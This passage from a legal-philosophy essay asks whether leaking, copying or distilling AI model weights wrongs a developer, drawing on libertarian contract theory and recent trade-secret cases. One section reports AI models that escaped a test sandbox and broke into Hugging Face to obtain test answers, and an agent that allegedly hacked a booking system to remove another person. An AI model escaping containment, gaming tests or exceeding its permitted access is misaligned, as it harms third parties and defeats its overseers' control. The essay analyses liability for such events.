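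In later notes to *The Title-Transfer Theory of Contract*, Kinsella endorses Barnett's view that people who agree to terms they haven't read do not thereby agree to radically unexpected ones. He adds that taking someone's property under such a buried term is a type of fraud. Under either theory, a developer could not collect a $5 million penalty it had hidden in an engineer's first-day paperwork.

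The legal philosopher Charles Fried held that promises bind people simply because they chose to make them. In a passage that Dominiak and Fegley quote, he writes that a promise puts "a new power" into another person's hands, because that person can count on the promisor's help. The developer let the engineer handle the weights because the engineer had made such a promise. Leaking them therefore wrongs the developer, even if the agreement names no sum and no court gets involved.

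Suppose somebody offers the engineer $50 million for the weights. The engineer takes the money, pays the $5 million bond and keeps $45 million. On Kinsella's theory of contract, the engineer has not broken the agreement, because the leak was only a condition that made the $5 million due, and the engineer paid it. Most people would say that the engineer had betrayed the developer and that the $5 million did not put this right. Fried can explain why, because the engineer promised to keep the secret, not just to pay for revealing it.

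Rothbard's main argument against enforcing promises is that if they were enforced, someone who promised to marry would have to go through with the wedding. But a promise can bind someone even if nobody is entitled to force them to keep it. Rothbard replies that making them pay damages rests on the same mistake, because nobody can own another person's promises or their own expectations. That may be a good reply to people who think promises bind because others rely on them, but it is weaker against Fried, who bases the duty on the promisor's choice.

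Kinsella also argues that basing contracts on reliance is circular, because the law protects only reasonable reliance, and relying on a promise is reasonable only if the law enforces it. He overlooks other reasons for trusting people. A developer might sensibly rely on an engineer who has kept secrets for twenty years, even in a country with no contract law.

Rothbard's theory is therefore better understood as an account of when courts may use force than of when one person wrongs another. He could agree with Fried that the engineer wronged the developer and still deny that the developer may collect anything for it.

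### An employee who signed nothing

Some employees handle secrets without signing a confidentiality agreement. They may still have agreed to confidentiality, because people can agree through their actions. Kinsella gives the example of a diner who agrees to pay for a meal by sitting down in a restaurant. In the same way, an engineer who accepts a pass to a locked server room, after hearing that everything inside is secret, has probably agreed to keep it secret. Barnett and Fried could each treat this as enough to bind the engineer, but neither would have much reason to bind a cleaner who finds a printout on a desk and has never heard of the secrecy rule.

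Title-transfer theory is harder to apply to the unsigned agreement. The diner's silence can transfer a definite sum because the restaurant's menu lists prices, but nobody has named a price for leaking the weights. Kinsella would have courts fill gaps in an agreement by asking what the parties would have agreed to if they had thought of it. The developer, however, would have asked for as much as it could get, and the engineer would have offered as little as possible. It is hard to see how a court could infer an agreement to transfer $5 million from that.

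Kinsella's default rules help the developer more when its complaint is about the use of its machines. A neighbour who comes to borrow sugar has implied permission to walk up the path and knock on the door. An employee likewise has implied permission to use the company's computers for work. Copying the weights onto a personal drive goes beyond that permission, and the developer can object even if the employee never signed an agreement.

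### Copying files on the company's machines

The case against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, depended on this kind of copying. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. In June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was founding one of his own. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

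The files described the chips, networking hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train and run large models. The Department of Justice did not list model weights among the secrets. When it announced the original indictment, it noted that Ding's job had given him access to confidential information, including information about AI models.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts on August 20 because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood, and MLex reported that the judge found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and the company he was forming.

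Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Miller reports a fine of $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

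A bond payable on disclosure might not have helped Google, because the department's account of the evidence describes Ding copying the files but does not describe him giving them to anyone. Google has a better claim as the owner of its machines. It let Ding use its network for his job, and he used it to collect files for himself. Kinsella counts any use of someone's property without their consent as aggression, so he can condemn this without relying on a promise.

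This result is odd for an account based on contract. If an engineer copies the weights without permission and publishes them, the developer can claim for the harm that followed from the trespass, just as Jed could claim for his spoiled bargain, and that harm might come to $1 billion. If the engineer already had a permitted copy at home and only broke the promise not to share it, the developer gets the $5 million bond. Most of what the engineer owes then depends on whether the copy was permitted, even though the developer's loss is the same and the second engineer's betrayal seems no less serious.

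Using a developer's machines is a trespass only if permission is missing at the time of use, so developers cannot close the gap just by making every promise a condition of access. If they could, an engineer who logged in and later criticized the company in public would count as a trespasser. If an engineer copied the file with permission in March and decided to leak it in June, the later decision does not make the copying a trespass. The developer could say that it gave permission only to people who meant to keep the secret, and an engineer who planned the leak from the start may have obtained access by fraud. But an engineer who changed their mind later has only broken a promise.

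In a second criminal case, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9, 2026. According to the allegations described in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the company found a recording device on September 30, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference room television. The company put a camera in the room, and the FBI says it filmed the engineer checking behind the television. The engineer is charged with intercepting, or trying to intercept, private conversations. The complaint does not explain what the engineer wanted the recordings for.

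OpenAI fired the engineer and said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The engineer first appeared in court on October 13. If the allegations are true, then on the contract-only account the recording was mainly a misuse of OpenAI's room and television, since the engineer allegedly had no authority to be in that room. Breaking any promise of confidentiality would be a second ground for complaint.

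### Leaving with know-how

A departing engineer remembers how the developer trained the model, which experiments failed and which data helped. An engineer who takes only this knowledge to a new job takes no files and misuses no computers. Whether they wrong the developer depends on what they agreed to. Broad agreements are a problem because an engineer cannot forget how to train models, so a promise never to use anything learned at work could amount to a promise never to work for another developer.

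Fried's view and Barnett's are both compatible with distinguishing a specific secret from general skill. An engineer who promised not to reveal a particular training recipe breaks that promise by writing it down for a new employer, but not by using general skill gained on the job, unless the agreement clearly covered that too. Many cases fall in between. For example, an engineer who remembers that a certain method failed may steer a new employer away from it without mentioning the old one.

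Rothbard would let the engineer leave, though he thought employers were free to agree among themselves not to hire someone who had walked out on a contract. But his theory could allow much of what he objected to. Suppose the engineer agrees to transfer $5 million on joining a competitor within five years. Rothbard would enforce this agreement because it transfers money on a condition. For an engineer with $2 million, it could be as effective as the court order he compared to slavery. He could answer that the engineer is still free to leave and pay, but the engineer would lose everything they own by doing so.

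### Leaking in the public interest

Suppose the engineer learns that the developer has hidden test results showing that its model can help people build a biological weapon. The engineer promised to keep those results secret too. Fried's view allows that a binding promise can be outweighed, so the engineer may be justified in giving the results to a regulator. The engineer would still owe the developer something, such as keeping the disclosure as narrow as possible. The European directive's exception for people who reveal misconduct protects some disclosures of this kind.

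Publishing the weights is much harder to justify than disclosing the test results that expose the danger, because it would give the dangerous model to anyone who wanted it, and nobody could take it back. An engineer might instead publish the weights out of a belief that no single company should control so powerful a model, but would then be deciding alone, for everybody, who ought to have the technology, after promising not to publish. The case for publishing would be stronger if the developer were about to use the model for something terrible and only a public release could stop it, though the engineer would have to be right about both.

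Under title-transfer theory, an employee's motive doesn't affect whether the bond is owed. Once the condition is met, the engineer who warns the regulator owes $5 million, just like the one who sold the file, unless the agreement makes an exception. Kinsella could find such an exception in his presumption of good faith. If courts ask what both sides would have agreed to had they foreseen the dispute, they might conclude that no honest developer would have asked its staff to conceal a danger to the public. This reasoning works well for disclosing the test results, but it would rarely excuse publishing the weights, since the agreement's main purpose was to keep them secret.

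## What wrong an intruder does by copying weights

Unlike the engineer, the intruder never promised the developer anything. On the contract-only account, the intruder can therefore wrong the developer only by using its machines without permission to get the file.

Rothbard reasoned this way about wiretapping. In *Knowledge, True and False*, a chapter of *The Ethics of Liberty* that the Mises Institute hosts online, he argued that wiretapping should be a crime because it invades the property of the person on the line. He dismissed the supposed invasion of privacy as "vague and woolly" and denied that anyone has a right to privacy. On his view, if Smith knows something true about Jones, Smith may print it because he owns his own head and the knowledge inside it. Jones only has a right to keep people out of his property.

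The same argument applies to servers. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password makes the developer's machines read the file and send it out without the developer's consent. On Rothbard's reasoning, the intruder would also be trespassing if they only used the server to run a chess program.

It is less clear whose property the intruder invades, because telephone wires usually belong to the telephone company and many developers run their models on rented servers. Kinsella points out that a car's owner can give a renter the right to use it temporarily. By the same reasoning, a developer that rents a whole server can object to anyone else's using it. A developer that pays a storage company to keep a backup has a weaker claim, because it has no right to any particular machine. Grimmelmann and Mulligan, in *Data Property*, would treat the storage company like a warehouse looking after a customer's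 goods, but that requires property rights in data, which Kinsella rejects.

Trespass to chattels is an old remedy in American courts for interference with movable belongings. Sharkey (2008), in *Trespass Torts and Self-Help for an Electronic Age*, describes its revival against spam, hacking and spyware. Some libertarians welcomed the revival. The Mises Institute's *Spyware and Trespass* argues that spam can be trespass because the spammer uses other people's equipment uninvited. It cites a case in which the internet provider CompuServe had a viable claim against a company that kept sending bulk email after repeated demands to stop.

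This remedy usually requires harm to the thing itself. According to Grimmelmann and Mulligan, the owner must show that the trespasser impaired its condition, quality or value, or put it out of use for a substantial time. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the Supreme Court of California rejected Intel's claim against a former employee who had emailed thousands of its staff, because the emails neither damaged its computers nor stopped them from working properly. An intruder who quietly copies a file may disturb the machines even less. Kinsella can still call the copying a trespass, because he counts any use of property without the owner's consent as aggression, but that doesn't settle how much the intruder owes.

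### What the intruder owes

Suppose the intruder copies a 2-terabyte file in four and a half hours. A server drawing one kilowatt would use less than a dollar's worth of electricity in that time, at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Sending the data might cost another $100, at 5 cents per gigabyte. Cleaning up would cost far more. After a break-in, Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and brought in outside forensic specialists. If similar work took ten specialists ten days, at $2,000 a day each, it would cost $200,000. If the intruder has to pay only for electricity, data transfer and clean-up, they would owe a little over $200,000.

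Now suppose the intruder publishes the weights. The developer had expected the model to earn $1.5 billion after running costs, but it earns only $500 million. If the intruder owes for all the harm the trespass caused, the debt includes the lost $1 billion, about 5,000 times the cost of the clean-up. It doesn't include the cost of training, because the developer would have spent that money anyway. If the intruder had instead left the file on a drive and never used it, the developer would have lost no income, and the two ways of calculating the debt would give the same answer.

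Kinsella's verdict on the oil story supports the larger sum, since he held the trespasser liable for the harm that followed. The view of Konrad Graf, another libertarian who denies that anyone can own bitcoin, supports it too. *Yes, You Should Own Bitcoin* (Slutskiy 2024) reports that Graf would make a burglar who steals the password to someone's bitcoins pay for the coins the victim loses. On Graf's view, the loss must result from a violation of the victim's rights over something ownable, such as a house or a computer, but the coins themselves need not be ownable.

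In a more recent note, Kinsella suggests a different measure. He says the victim of a physical invasion gets a right to respond in kind and can sell that right back to the wrongdoer. The price depends on the physical damage, each side's bargaining power and the victim's preferences. For a developer, responding in kind might mean using the intruder's computers for four and a half hours. A teenager with an old laptop would pay little to prevent that, while a company with secret weights of its own would pay a great deal. The debt would then depend partly on what the intruder has to lose, which is an odd way to compensate the developer for its loss.

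Graf's rule is also hard to combine with the view that people have a right to the physical integrity of their property but not to its value. Grimmelmann and Mulligan imagine a customer who picks up a bookshop's USB drive from the counter, copies the shop's private inventory list and puts the drive back. The customer is liable, because the list is probably a trade secret. If the customer had instead copied free public-domain novels from the drive, the shop would have no claim, because the brief use did no harm. The customer does the same thing to the drive in both cases, and under existing law only trade secrecy distinguishes them.

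Kinsella cannot rely on trade secret law in this way. *Breaking into an Empty House* (2019) examines cases where American law forbids breaking into a computer but doesn't protect the information taken from it. Kinsella thinks nobody owns information, so for him every break-in is like that. He can say that the trespass caused the loss, but that alone doesn't make the intruder liable for it. Suppose two salespeople are racing to reach a customer, and one wins by cutting across the other's field. Without the trespass, the loser would have made the sale, yet few people would make the winner pay for more than the trampled crops.

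A better rule would make trespassers pay for the kinds of harm that the owner was trying to prevent by keeping people out. Farmers don't fence their fields to slow down rival salespeople, but developers lock their servers largely to keep their weights secret, so the intruder would owe the $1 billion. The rule also fits Tucker's idea that other rights protect our private ideas. Kinsella would have to concede that owning a server protects the secrecy of what is on it, and that the damages depend on what the secret is worth. He could probably accept that, because the rule applies only to trespassers.

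Even under a theory that counts only physical use, the intruder might owe a large sum. Someone who sneaks into a cinema owes the price of a ticket, although the wear on the seat costs the cinema almost nothing. Similarly, the developer could claim what it would have charged for four and a half hours' unrestricted use of a server with secret weights on it. It would have charged close to the value of the weights, if it had agreed at all. Kinsella might object that this price wrongly counts the value of the information, but the objection seems weak because the rent for any property depends on what the tenant can do with it.

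### Whether the intruder may keep the copy

A court may be able to order the intruder to delete the copy, even though it is on the intruder's own drive and, on the contract-only account, the developer does not own the numbers stored there. According to Slutskiy, Kinsella would allow a court to make a fraudulent seller of bitcoin send back coins the seller still has, even though Kinsella thinks nobody owns them. The order only makes the wrongdoer repair the wrong. Deleting the weights would also repair the wrong, and the intruder would lose nothing they had before the break-in. If the court acted before the intruder published the file, it could prevent most of the $1 billion loss.

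Money the intruder has already made is a harder problem. Suppose the intruder secretly ran the model in a country where the developer sells nothing, and took in $20 million. The developer has lost no sales. Grimmelmann and Mulligan point out that the law of restitution can make a conscious wrongdoer give up gains that exceed the victim's loss. Otherwise, anyone who expected to gain more than the owner could prove in damages would have a reason to take things without asking. They cite *Olwell v. Nye & Nissen* (1946), where a court let the owner of an egg-washing machine recover for its unauthorised use.

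That case fits the contract-only account only partly. The egg company profited by running somebody else's machine, whereas the intruder used the developer's server for four and a half hours and then made the $20 million with their own chips. Kinsella would have to treat the later income as a product of the trespass or let the intruder keep it. Even if he treated it as a product of the trespass, the developer might not get all of it. If the intruder spent $15 million on chips and staff, only $5 million was profit, and some of that may have come from the intruder's own work.

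### The dispute over bitcoin

Bitcoin is a digital currency with a ledger that records who can spend which coins. About 10,000 computers around the world hold copies of the ledger. To spend a coin, a person needs its secret number, called a private key. In a 2019 talk, *Nobody Owns Bitcoin*, Kinsella argued that owning a coin would mean owning information on thousands of other people's computers. He compared this to claiming that the owner of a red bicycle owns its colour, and therefore has a claim on every other red bicycle.

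Kinsella later made up a simpler currency, Hoppecoin, with a single ledger that he runs on his own computer. Its only rule is that whoever enters the correct key may transfer the coin. In his example, B guesses A's key and spends A's coin, which is worth about $80,000. Kinsella says that B has stolen nothing and done nothing wrong, as long as B did not trespass or break a contract to get the key. He adds that B would not have to give the coin back even if B still had it.

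This does not excuse an intruder who guesses a developer's password. The owner of the Hoppecoin ledger has agreed to let anyone with the right key use it, but the developer has not agreed to let in anyone who guesses the password. The cases would be more alike if the developer left an encrypted copy of its weights on a public file-sharing site, and a stranger downloaded it, as the site allows, and guessed the key at home. The stranger would not have used anyone's machine without permission, so on Kinsella's view they would have wronged nobody.

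Slutskiy agrees with Kinsella about patents and copyright but thinks bitcoin is different. He accepts that property exists to settle conflicts over things that two people cannot both use, and argues that bitcoin is such a thing even though it consists of information. If two people have the key to a coin and one spends it, the other no longer can. Slutskiy imagines that A leaves a key written on paper, and B reads it through a telescope from across the street and takes the coin. B has neither trespassed nor broken a contract, so this is theft only if A owned the coin.

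A developer can't use this argument against someone who copies its weights, because both can run the model at the same time. Slutskiy quotes Graf's observation that someone who sells a song file still has the original, while someone who sells a bitcoin no longer has it. Weights are like the song file. Slutskiy also mentions that bitcoins are expensive to produce, though he doesn't rely on this. The first copy of a model's weights is expensive too, but the intruder's copy costs almost nothing to make.

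If an intruder deleted the developer's only copy of the weights, or locked the developer out of them, the developer would be in the position of the person who lost the coin. Grimmelmann and Mulligan propose property rights in data that would protect people from losing access in this way, but would give them no new right to stop others from copying their data. So a libertarian could accept ownership of bitcoin, and even some ownership of data, without accepting that copying weights is theft.

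### Getting the information without breaking in

Slutskiy's telescope resembles a real case. In 1969 two photographers flew over a methanol plant that the chemical company du Pont was building in Texas. They took pictures for a client they refused to name. The plant did not yet have a roof, and du Pont said the pictures would reveal a secret process. The photographers had not set foot on du Pont's land, broken any aviation rule or promised the company anything. In *du Pont v. Christopher* (1970), a federal appeals court nevertheless allowed the company to sue them for using improper means. The court thought du Pont should not have to pay for a roof over an unfinished plant just to stop spying from the air.

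On the contract-only account, the photographers did nothing wrong. Palmer would probably add that paying for a roof was du Pont's responsibility, just as a cinema has to pay for its walls. The court could not rely on trespass or contract, so it appealed to standards of commercial morality. Lemley (2008) writes in *The Surprising Virtues of Treating Trade Secrets as IP Rights* that courts and scholars have struggled for over a century to explain why the law protects trade secrets. The du Pont case helps show why this is hard, since the court condemned the photographers without identifying any ordinary right they had violated.

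Aerial photography is less of a threat to weights than to a factory. A spy who photographed 10,000 weights per second from a screen would need more than three years to record a trillion of them. A spy could more easily photograph a password or a diagram of the training method, but using the password to get the file would mean trespassing on the developer's machines.

Suppose instead that someone at the developer accidentally puts the weights on the web without a password. Kerr (2016), in *Norms of Computer Trespass*, argues that whether an entry is a trespass depends on shared expectations about the place. People may walk into an unlocked flower shop during business hours, but not into an unlocked house. Kerr thinks the web is more like the shop, and that a visit to a site should count as unauthorised only if the visitor bypasses an identity check, such as a password. A hard-to-guess address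 is not such a check. Under this rule, a stranger who finds and downloads the weights is not trespassing.

The contract-only account does not have to accept Kerr's rule, which he proposed partly because computer trespass can carry years in prison. A libertarian could ask what a visitor would reasonably think the owner had agreed to. If the file has a dull name and sits among public downloads, the visitor may think anyone is free to take it. If the folder is marked "internal only" and the file is named after an unreleased model, the visitor is more like a shopper who walks past an "Employees Only" sign, which Kerr accepts can be trespass in a real shop. But if a notice is enough, website owners can turn people into trespassers by writing strict terms of use. That is a good reason to keep such cases out of the criminal courts, but it doesn't make it all right to ignore a clear notice.

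A rival may not need to copy the weights, because it can distil the model by questioning it in bulk. US agencies accused six Chinese firms of doing this in September 2026. Suppose the developer charges $10 per million tokens, the pieces of text that a model produces. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost the rival $20,000. It is hard to say that a rival who pays this has stolen any computing, because the developer invited questions and was paid its price.

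The developer has a better argument if it has told the rival to stay away. According to the Mises Institute's *Spam, Spyware, Spiders and Trespass*, eBay convinced a judge in 2000 that another company had trespassed by using automated programs to collect auction data from its site without consent. The programs had barely burdened eBay's servers. By that reasoning, a rival that returns under false names after a ban commits trespass, and probably fraud. A customer that signs up honestly and later decides to train a model on the answers has at most broken its contract, because it had permission when it asked the questions.

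A pending American case may clarify whether accessing a website after its owner forbids it is a federal hacking crime. In the dispute, which Kerr (2026) discusses, Amazon told the AI company Perplexity to stay away from its site, but Perplexity continued to offer an agent that can help customers shop there. An appeals court heard arguments in June 2026, at an early stage of the case.

Even if querying a model in bulk is sometimes a trespass, the rival would owe little for using the developer's computers, because it has already paid for the computing. The developer would have to seek compensation for the competition that followed. That claim is weaker than its claim against the intruder, because the rival never got the weights and had to train its own model.

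### When the intruder is an AI agent

The system that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 turned out to be a group of OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2026) said it had been testing their hacking ability with some usual safeguards turned off. The models escaped from an isolated test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) says they did this without direct human instruction.

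Hugging Face owned or rented the machines and had not agreed to this use of them, so someone seems to owe it at least the cost of the clean-up. But it is not obvious who, on Kinsella's theory, which holds people responsible for their actions and not for what their property does. If a thief stabs someone with my stolen knife, I am not to blame. On this view, OpenAI is not responsible merely because it owns the models, but here there was no thief to blame instead.

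Kinsella also defines aggression as intentional, in a passage that Slutskiy quotes. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended to enter Hugging Face's systems, so if the definition is taken literally, Hugging Face would have to pay for the damage itself. Rothbard wanted the law to judge an act by its objective nature and ignore the motive. That helps the case against OpenAI a little, but one still has to identify something that OpenAI did.

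OpenAI chose models that were good at breaking into computers, turned off some of their safeguards, gave them a hacking task and relied on a barrier that failed. It ran this test for its own purposes, and Hugging Face had no part in it. OpenAI should therefore pay Hugging Face's costs, just as a farmer whose stubble fire burns a neighbour's barn owes the neighbour for the barn, even if the farmer took care. OpenAI says that the environment was highly isolated and that the models exploited a previously unknown flaw. This may make it less blameworthy, but it is not a good reason to leave Hugging Face with the bill.

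American law may lead to the same result. Cohen and colleagues think a prosecutor or a victim could argue that OpenAI was reckless. But the provision they rely on requires *intentional* access to a computer as well as reckless damage, so it doesn't obviously cover an escape that nobody intended. They also cite a 1991 decision upholding the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through other people's computers without further direction from him. But Morris had released the program onto a network, while OpenAI was trying to keep its models contained. No court had yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the break-in. In *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), Clyde & Co expects legal responsibility to stay with the organisations that develop, deploy or control the systems.

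An agent's user can also share the blame for an intrusion. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else from the class. If the user had no reason to expect this, the company that supplied the agent seems more responsible than he does. If he had seen it do the same thing before and asked again, he would be partly to blame.

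Responsibility is clearer when people send an agent in deliberately. If researchers at a security company tell their AI agents to try to get into a developer's business systems, and the agents succeed, the researchers are as responsible as if they had broken in themselves.

The researchers have to argue that they had permission. Many companies run bug-bounty programmes, which invite outsiders to look for security flaws and pay for useful reports, as long as the outsiders follow the rules. The developer might say the researchers broke its rules, while the researchers say they followed research standards. Both could be right, because a researcher can follow professional standards without having the owner's permission. On the contract-only account, only the owner's permission matters, so if the researchers broke a rule about which systems they could enter, they trespassed, even if their report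 helped the developer fix a serious flaw.

The models that broke into Hugging Face were looking for test answers, but an agent could also take weights without being told to. Suppose an escaped model brought back a copy of another developer's weights. The company running the test would owe the other developer redress for the break-in, and would also hold a file it never asked for. Once its staff found the file, they would have to decide whether to delete it, and if they kept it, they could no longer blame the model for the company's having it.

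## Whether a rival who solicits a leak shares the wrong

Suppose the person who offers the engineer $50 million for the developer's weights works for a rival company. The developer will want to hold the rival responsible, because the engineer's savings would cover only a tiny part of the damage and the rival is probably the only party that could pay for it. But the rival did not break into the developer's systems, and the contract-only account seems to rule out holding it responsible because it never agreed to keep the secret.

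### The getaway driver

Kinsella thinks a rival who solicits a leak can be liable. In his soft-drink example, the employee breaks the promise of secrecy only by revealing the formula, not by moving to a competitor or remembering the formula there. A competitor that asks for the formula is therefore taking part in a breach that has not happened yet. Kinsella compares the competitor to a getaway driver, or to a mafia boss who orders a killing, and would let courts stop it from using the secret "in narrowly defined cases".

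This argument does not make the rival a party to the engineer's contract. A getaway driver has no contract with the bank either, but is guilty because nobody may help to rob it. The argument also explains why timing matters. The engineer cannot disclose the weights without a recipient, so a rival that takes delivery supplies a necessary part of the breach, while someone who only hears about the breach afterward has contributed nothing to it.

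Kinsella is less clear about how much the rival has to do. He first suggests that a competitor might count as an accomplice if it wants the secret and knows that the employee is breaking a contract, then says that it is one if it "actively solicits" the disclosure. Rad Geek's *Posts from January 2013* (2013) quotes him as saying, in an online discussion twelve years later, that trade secret "should just be a private contract". That would abolish any special claim against the rival, but the getaway-driver argument could survive because it relies on a general rule about accomplices.

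### Rothbard on bribes

Rothbard's view of bribery suggests that the rival does not share the wrong. In *The Ethics of Bribery*, a chapter of *The Ethics of Liberty* republished by Mises Daily, a supplier called Black pays Green, a company's purchasing agent, to buy Black's materials. Rothbard argued that only Green does wrong, because Green's job implicitly requires buying in the company's interest. In his view, Black has merely lowered the price and given the discount to Green, and is not responsible for how the company runs its affairs. He thought that people who blame the payer for corrupting the taker deny that the taker has free will.

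The point about the discount does not help the rival, which is not selling the developer anything. But Rothbard reached the same verdict on payola, where a record company pays a disc jockey to play its records more often. The record company gives the station no discount, and pays only for the disc jockey to favour its records in breach of a duty to the station. Rothbard would still prosecute only the disc jockey. By that reasoning, the rival may offer the engineer $50 million, and only the engineer does wrong if they accept. (Rothbard might still object to the rival's using the weights, on the ground that the developer had kept back the right to pass them on.)

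Walter Block, an American economist who follows Rothbard on much else, disagrees with him about whether paying a bribe is wrong. According to McGee's *The Rothbard-Block Theory of Bribery* (2023), both condemn an employee who takes a bribe, unless the employee tells the employer and hands over the money. Block also condemns the payer, for aiding and abetting the employee.

In *Libertarian Theory of Bribery and Incitement*, Dominiak and Block (2017) argue that Rothbard should have agreed. Rothbard held that a speaker who urges a crowd to riot is innocent, provided that the speaker has no other part in the crimes. Someone who pays for a breach of contract has plainly done more than urge it.

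Another problem with Rothbard's appeal to free will is that it would excuse a client who hires a hit man. O'Neill and Block (2013) point out in *Inchoate Crime, Accessories, and Constructive Malice in Libertarian Law* that the hit man is free to turn down the job, yet the client is still guilty. They add that an orator has to persuade the crowd that the victim deserves to suffer, while the client only has to name the victim and pay. The rival resembles the client because it doesn't have to convince the engineer that the developer's secrecy is unjust. Rothbard himself thought the mastermind of a criminal gang was even more implicated than the other members, although they too could have refused. Block therefore has the stronger argument, as long as the engineer's leak violates the developer's rights.

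### Whether there is a violation to assist

That condition is hard for some libertarians to meet. O'Neill and Block hold that people are guilty of conspiracy only if they agree to aggress against a person or property, and that nobody can be an accessory to a crime that never happened. Under title-transfer theory, an engineer who leaks the weights and pays the $5 million bond has not broken the agreement. The rival therefore seems no guiltier than someone who pays a tenant to move out early and covers the lease's fee for leaving.

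The bond then works like a price. The rival has to offer the engineer only a little more than $5 million, about half a percent of what the weights cost to develop. The developer would collect more from an engineer who sold the weights than from one who gave them away, because an engineer with only $2 million could use the rival's money to pay the whole bond.

Kinsella's argument about the getaway driver depends on his 2001 view that the employee violates the company's contractual rights, a view his later theory of contract seems to rule out. Rothbard's claim that Green "invaded the property rights of his employers" has a similar problem. A promise to buy wisely is a promise about one's own conduct, like the actor's promise to appear at the theatre, which Rothbard thought no court should enforce. Rothbard could answer that Green spent the company's money in a way it had not authorised, and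 that the disc jockey misused the station's airtime.

The developer's best answer is similar. The rival usually wants a file stored on machines that the developer controls. On Kinsella's view, an engineer who copies it for the rival commits a trespass by using those machines without permission, even if the engineer pays the bond. A rival that knowingly asks for the copy has therefore ordered a trespass. It should share the engineer's liability for the resulting harm, which might come to $1 billion, even if nobody owns information and the promise of secrecy is unenforceable.

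This answer fails if the engineer already has a permitted copy at home. If the confidentiality agreement made the engineer's drive belong to the developer, a rival that accepted the drive would be taking the developer's property. But the engineer could avoid this by uploading the file instead. The answer also does not help if the engineer describes a training method from memory.

To condemn the rival in those cases, a libertarian has to accept Fried's view that breaking a promise wrongs the person who received it. On that view, the rival deliberately helps the engineer wrong the developer. This seems closer to what is objectionable about the rival's conduct, which does not depend on whether the engineer's copy was permitted. But Rothbard could treat this criticism as purely moral, as he could with the engineer.

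### Inducing breach of contract

Courts have long called what the rival does inducing breach of contract. In the English case of *Lumley v. Gye* (1853), the singer Johanna Wagner had agreed to sing only at Benjamin Lumley's theatre, and Frederick Gye, who ran a rival opera house, persuaded her to break the agreement. Gye argued that even if this was true, Lumley had no claim against him, but the court disagreed. Rothbard would probably have sided with Gye. If a theatre has no claim against an actor who stays away, it is hard to see how it could have one against whoever lured the actor elsewhere.

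*Tortious Interference* (2012) quotes an American definition of the wrong, which covers anyone who "intentionally and improperly" interferes with a contract by inducing one party not to perform it. The definition excludes contracts to marry, so the law can protect other promises without leading to the forced marriages that Rothbard feared.

The English requirements are close to Kinsella's idea of an accomplice. *Tort of Inducing a Breach of Contract (Collatory Case)* (Hill, 2025) takes them from a 2024 Court of Appeal decision. Someone must break a contract, and the defendant must have persuaded, encouraged or assisted them. The defendant must also have known of the contract, known that its conduct would lead to a breach, and intended the breach as an end or as a means. A rival that pays the engineer for the weights, knowing that the engineer promised to keep them secret, meets all of these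 requirements.

Trade secret law reaches beyond people who knowingly induce a breach of contract. The National Law Review's *New Jersey District Court Allows Trade Secret Misappropriation Claims to Proceed* describes *Baxter v. HQ Specialty Pharma*, in which a judge rejected a claim that a company had interfered with a former employee's contract, because such a claim requires actual knowledge of the contract. The judge let the trade secret claims against the same company continue. Someone who holds the contract-only account can accept the rule against inducing a breach more easily than the rest of trade secret law, because that rule applies only to people who knowingly take part in a breach.

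Some American courts do not require a breach of contract for a claim of interference. According to the summary in FindLaw's *ASDI, Inc. v. Beard Research, Inc* (2010), the Supreme Court of Delaware held that such a claim can succeed even if the person the defendant induced to end the contract did so lawfully, because the focus is on the defendant's own wrongful conduct. That might help a developer whose engineer had paid the bond and owed nothing more. But it does not answer the libertarian objection, because one still has to explain why it is wrongful to pay somebody to do what they are entitled to do.

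### xAI's case against OpenAI

In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that former employees had taken confidential information, including source code. According to Sarah Tishler of the law firm Beck Reed Riden, xAI alleged that an engineer, Xuechen Li, had uploaded xAI's entire source code to a personal cloud account, and that another employee had copied code to a personal device before joining OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI amend it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports that she wrote that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI.

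The amended complaint focused on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. According to The Law Reporters' *US Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, xAI alleged that OpenAI wanted insights about xAI's forthcoming Grok 4 model because it knew its own next upgrade could not compete on advanced reasoning. Lin answered that interviewers routinely discuss a candidate's previous work, and that employers would otherwise risk liability whenever they asked about it. OpenAI says Li never worked there and that it obtained no xAI secrets.

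Lin dismissed the case for good on June 15. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), she found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal confidential information, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. Tishler adds that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received what the employees took. MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that xAI appealed in July, and the appeal was apparently still pending in early December 2026.

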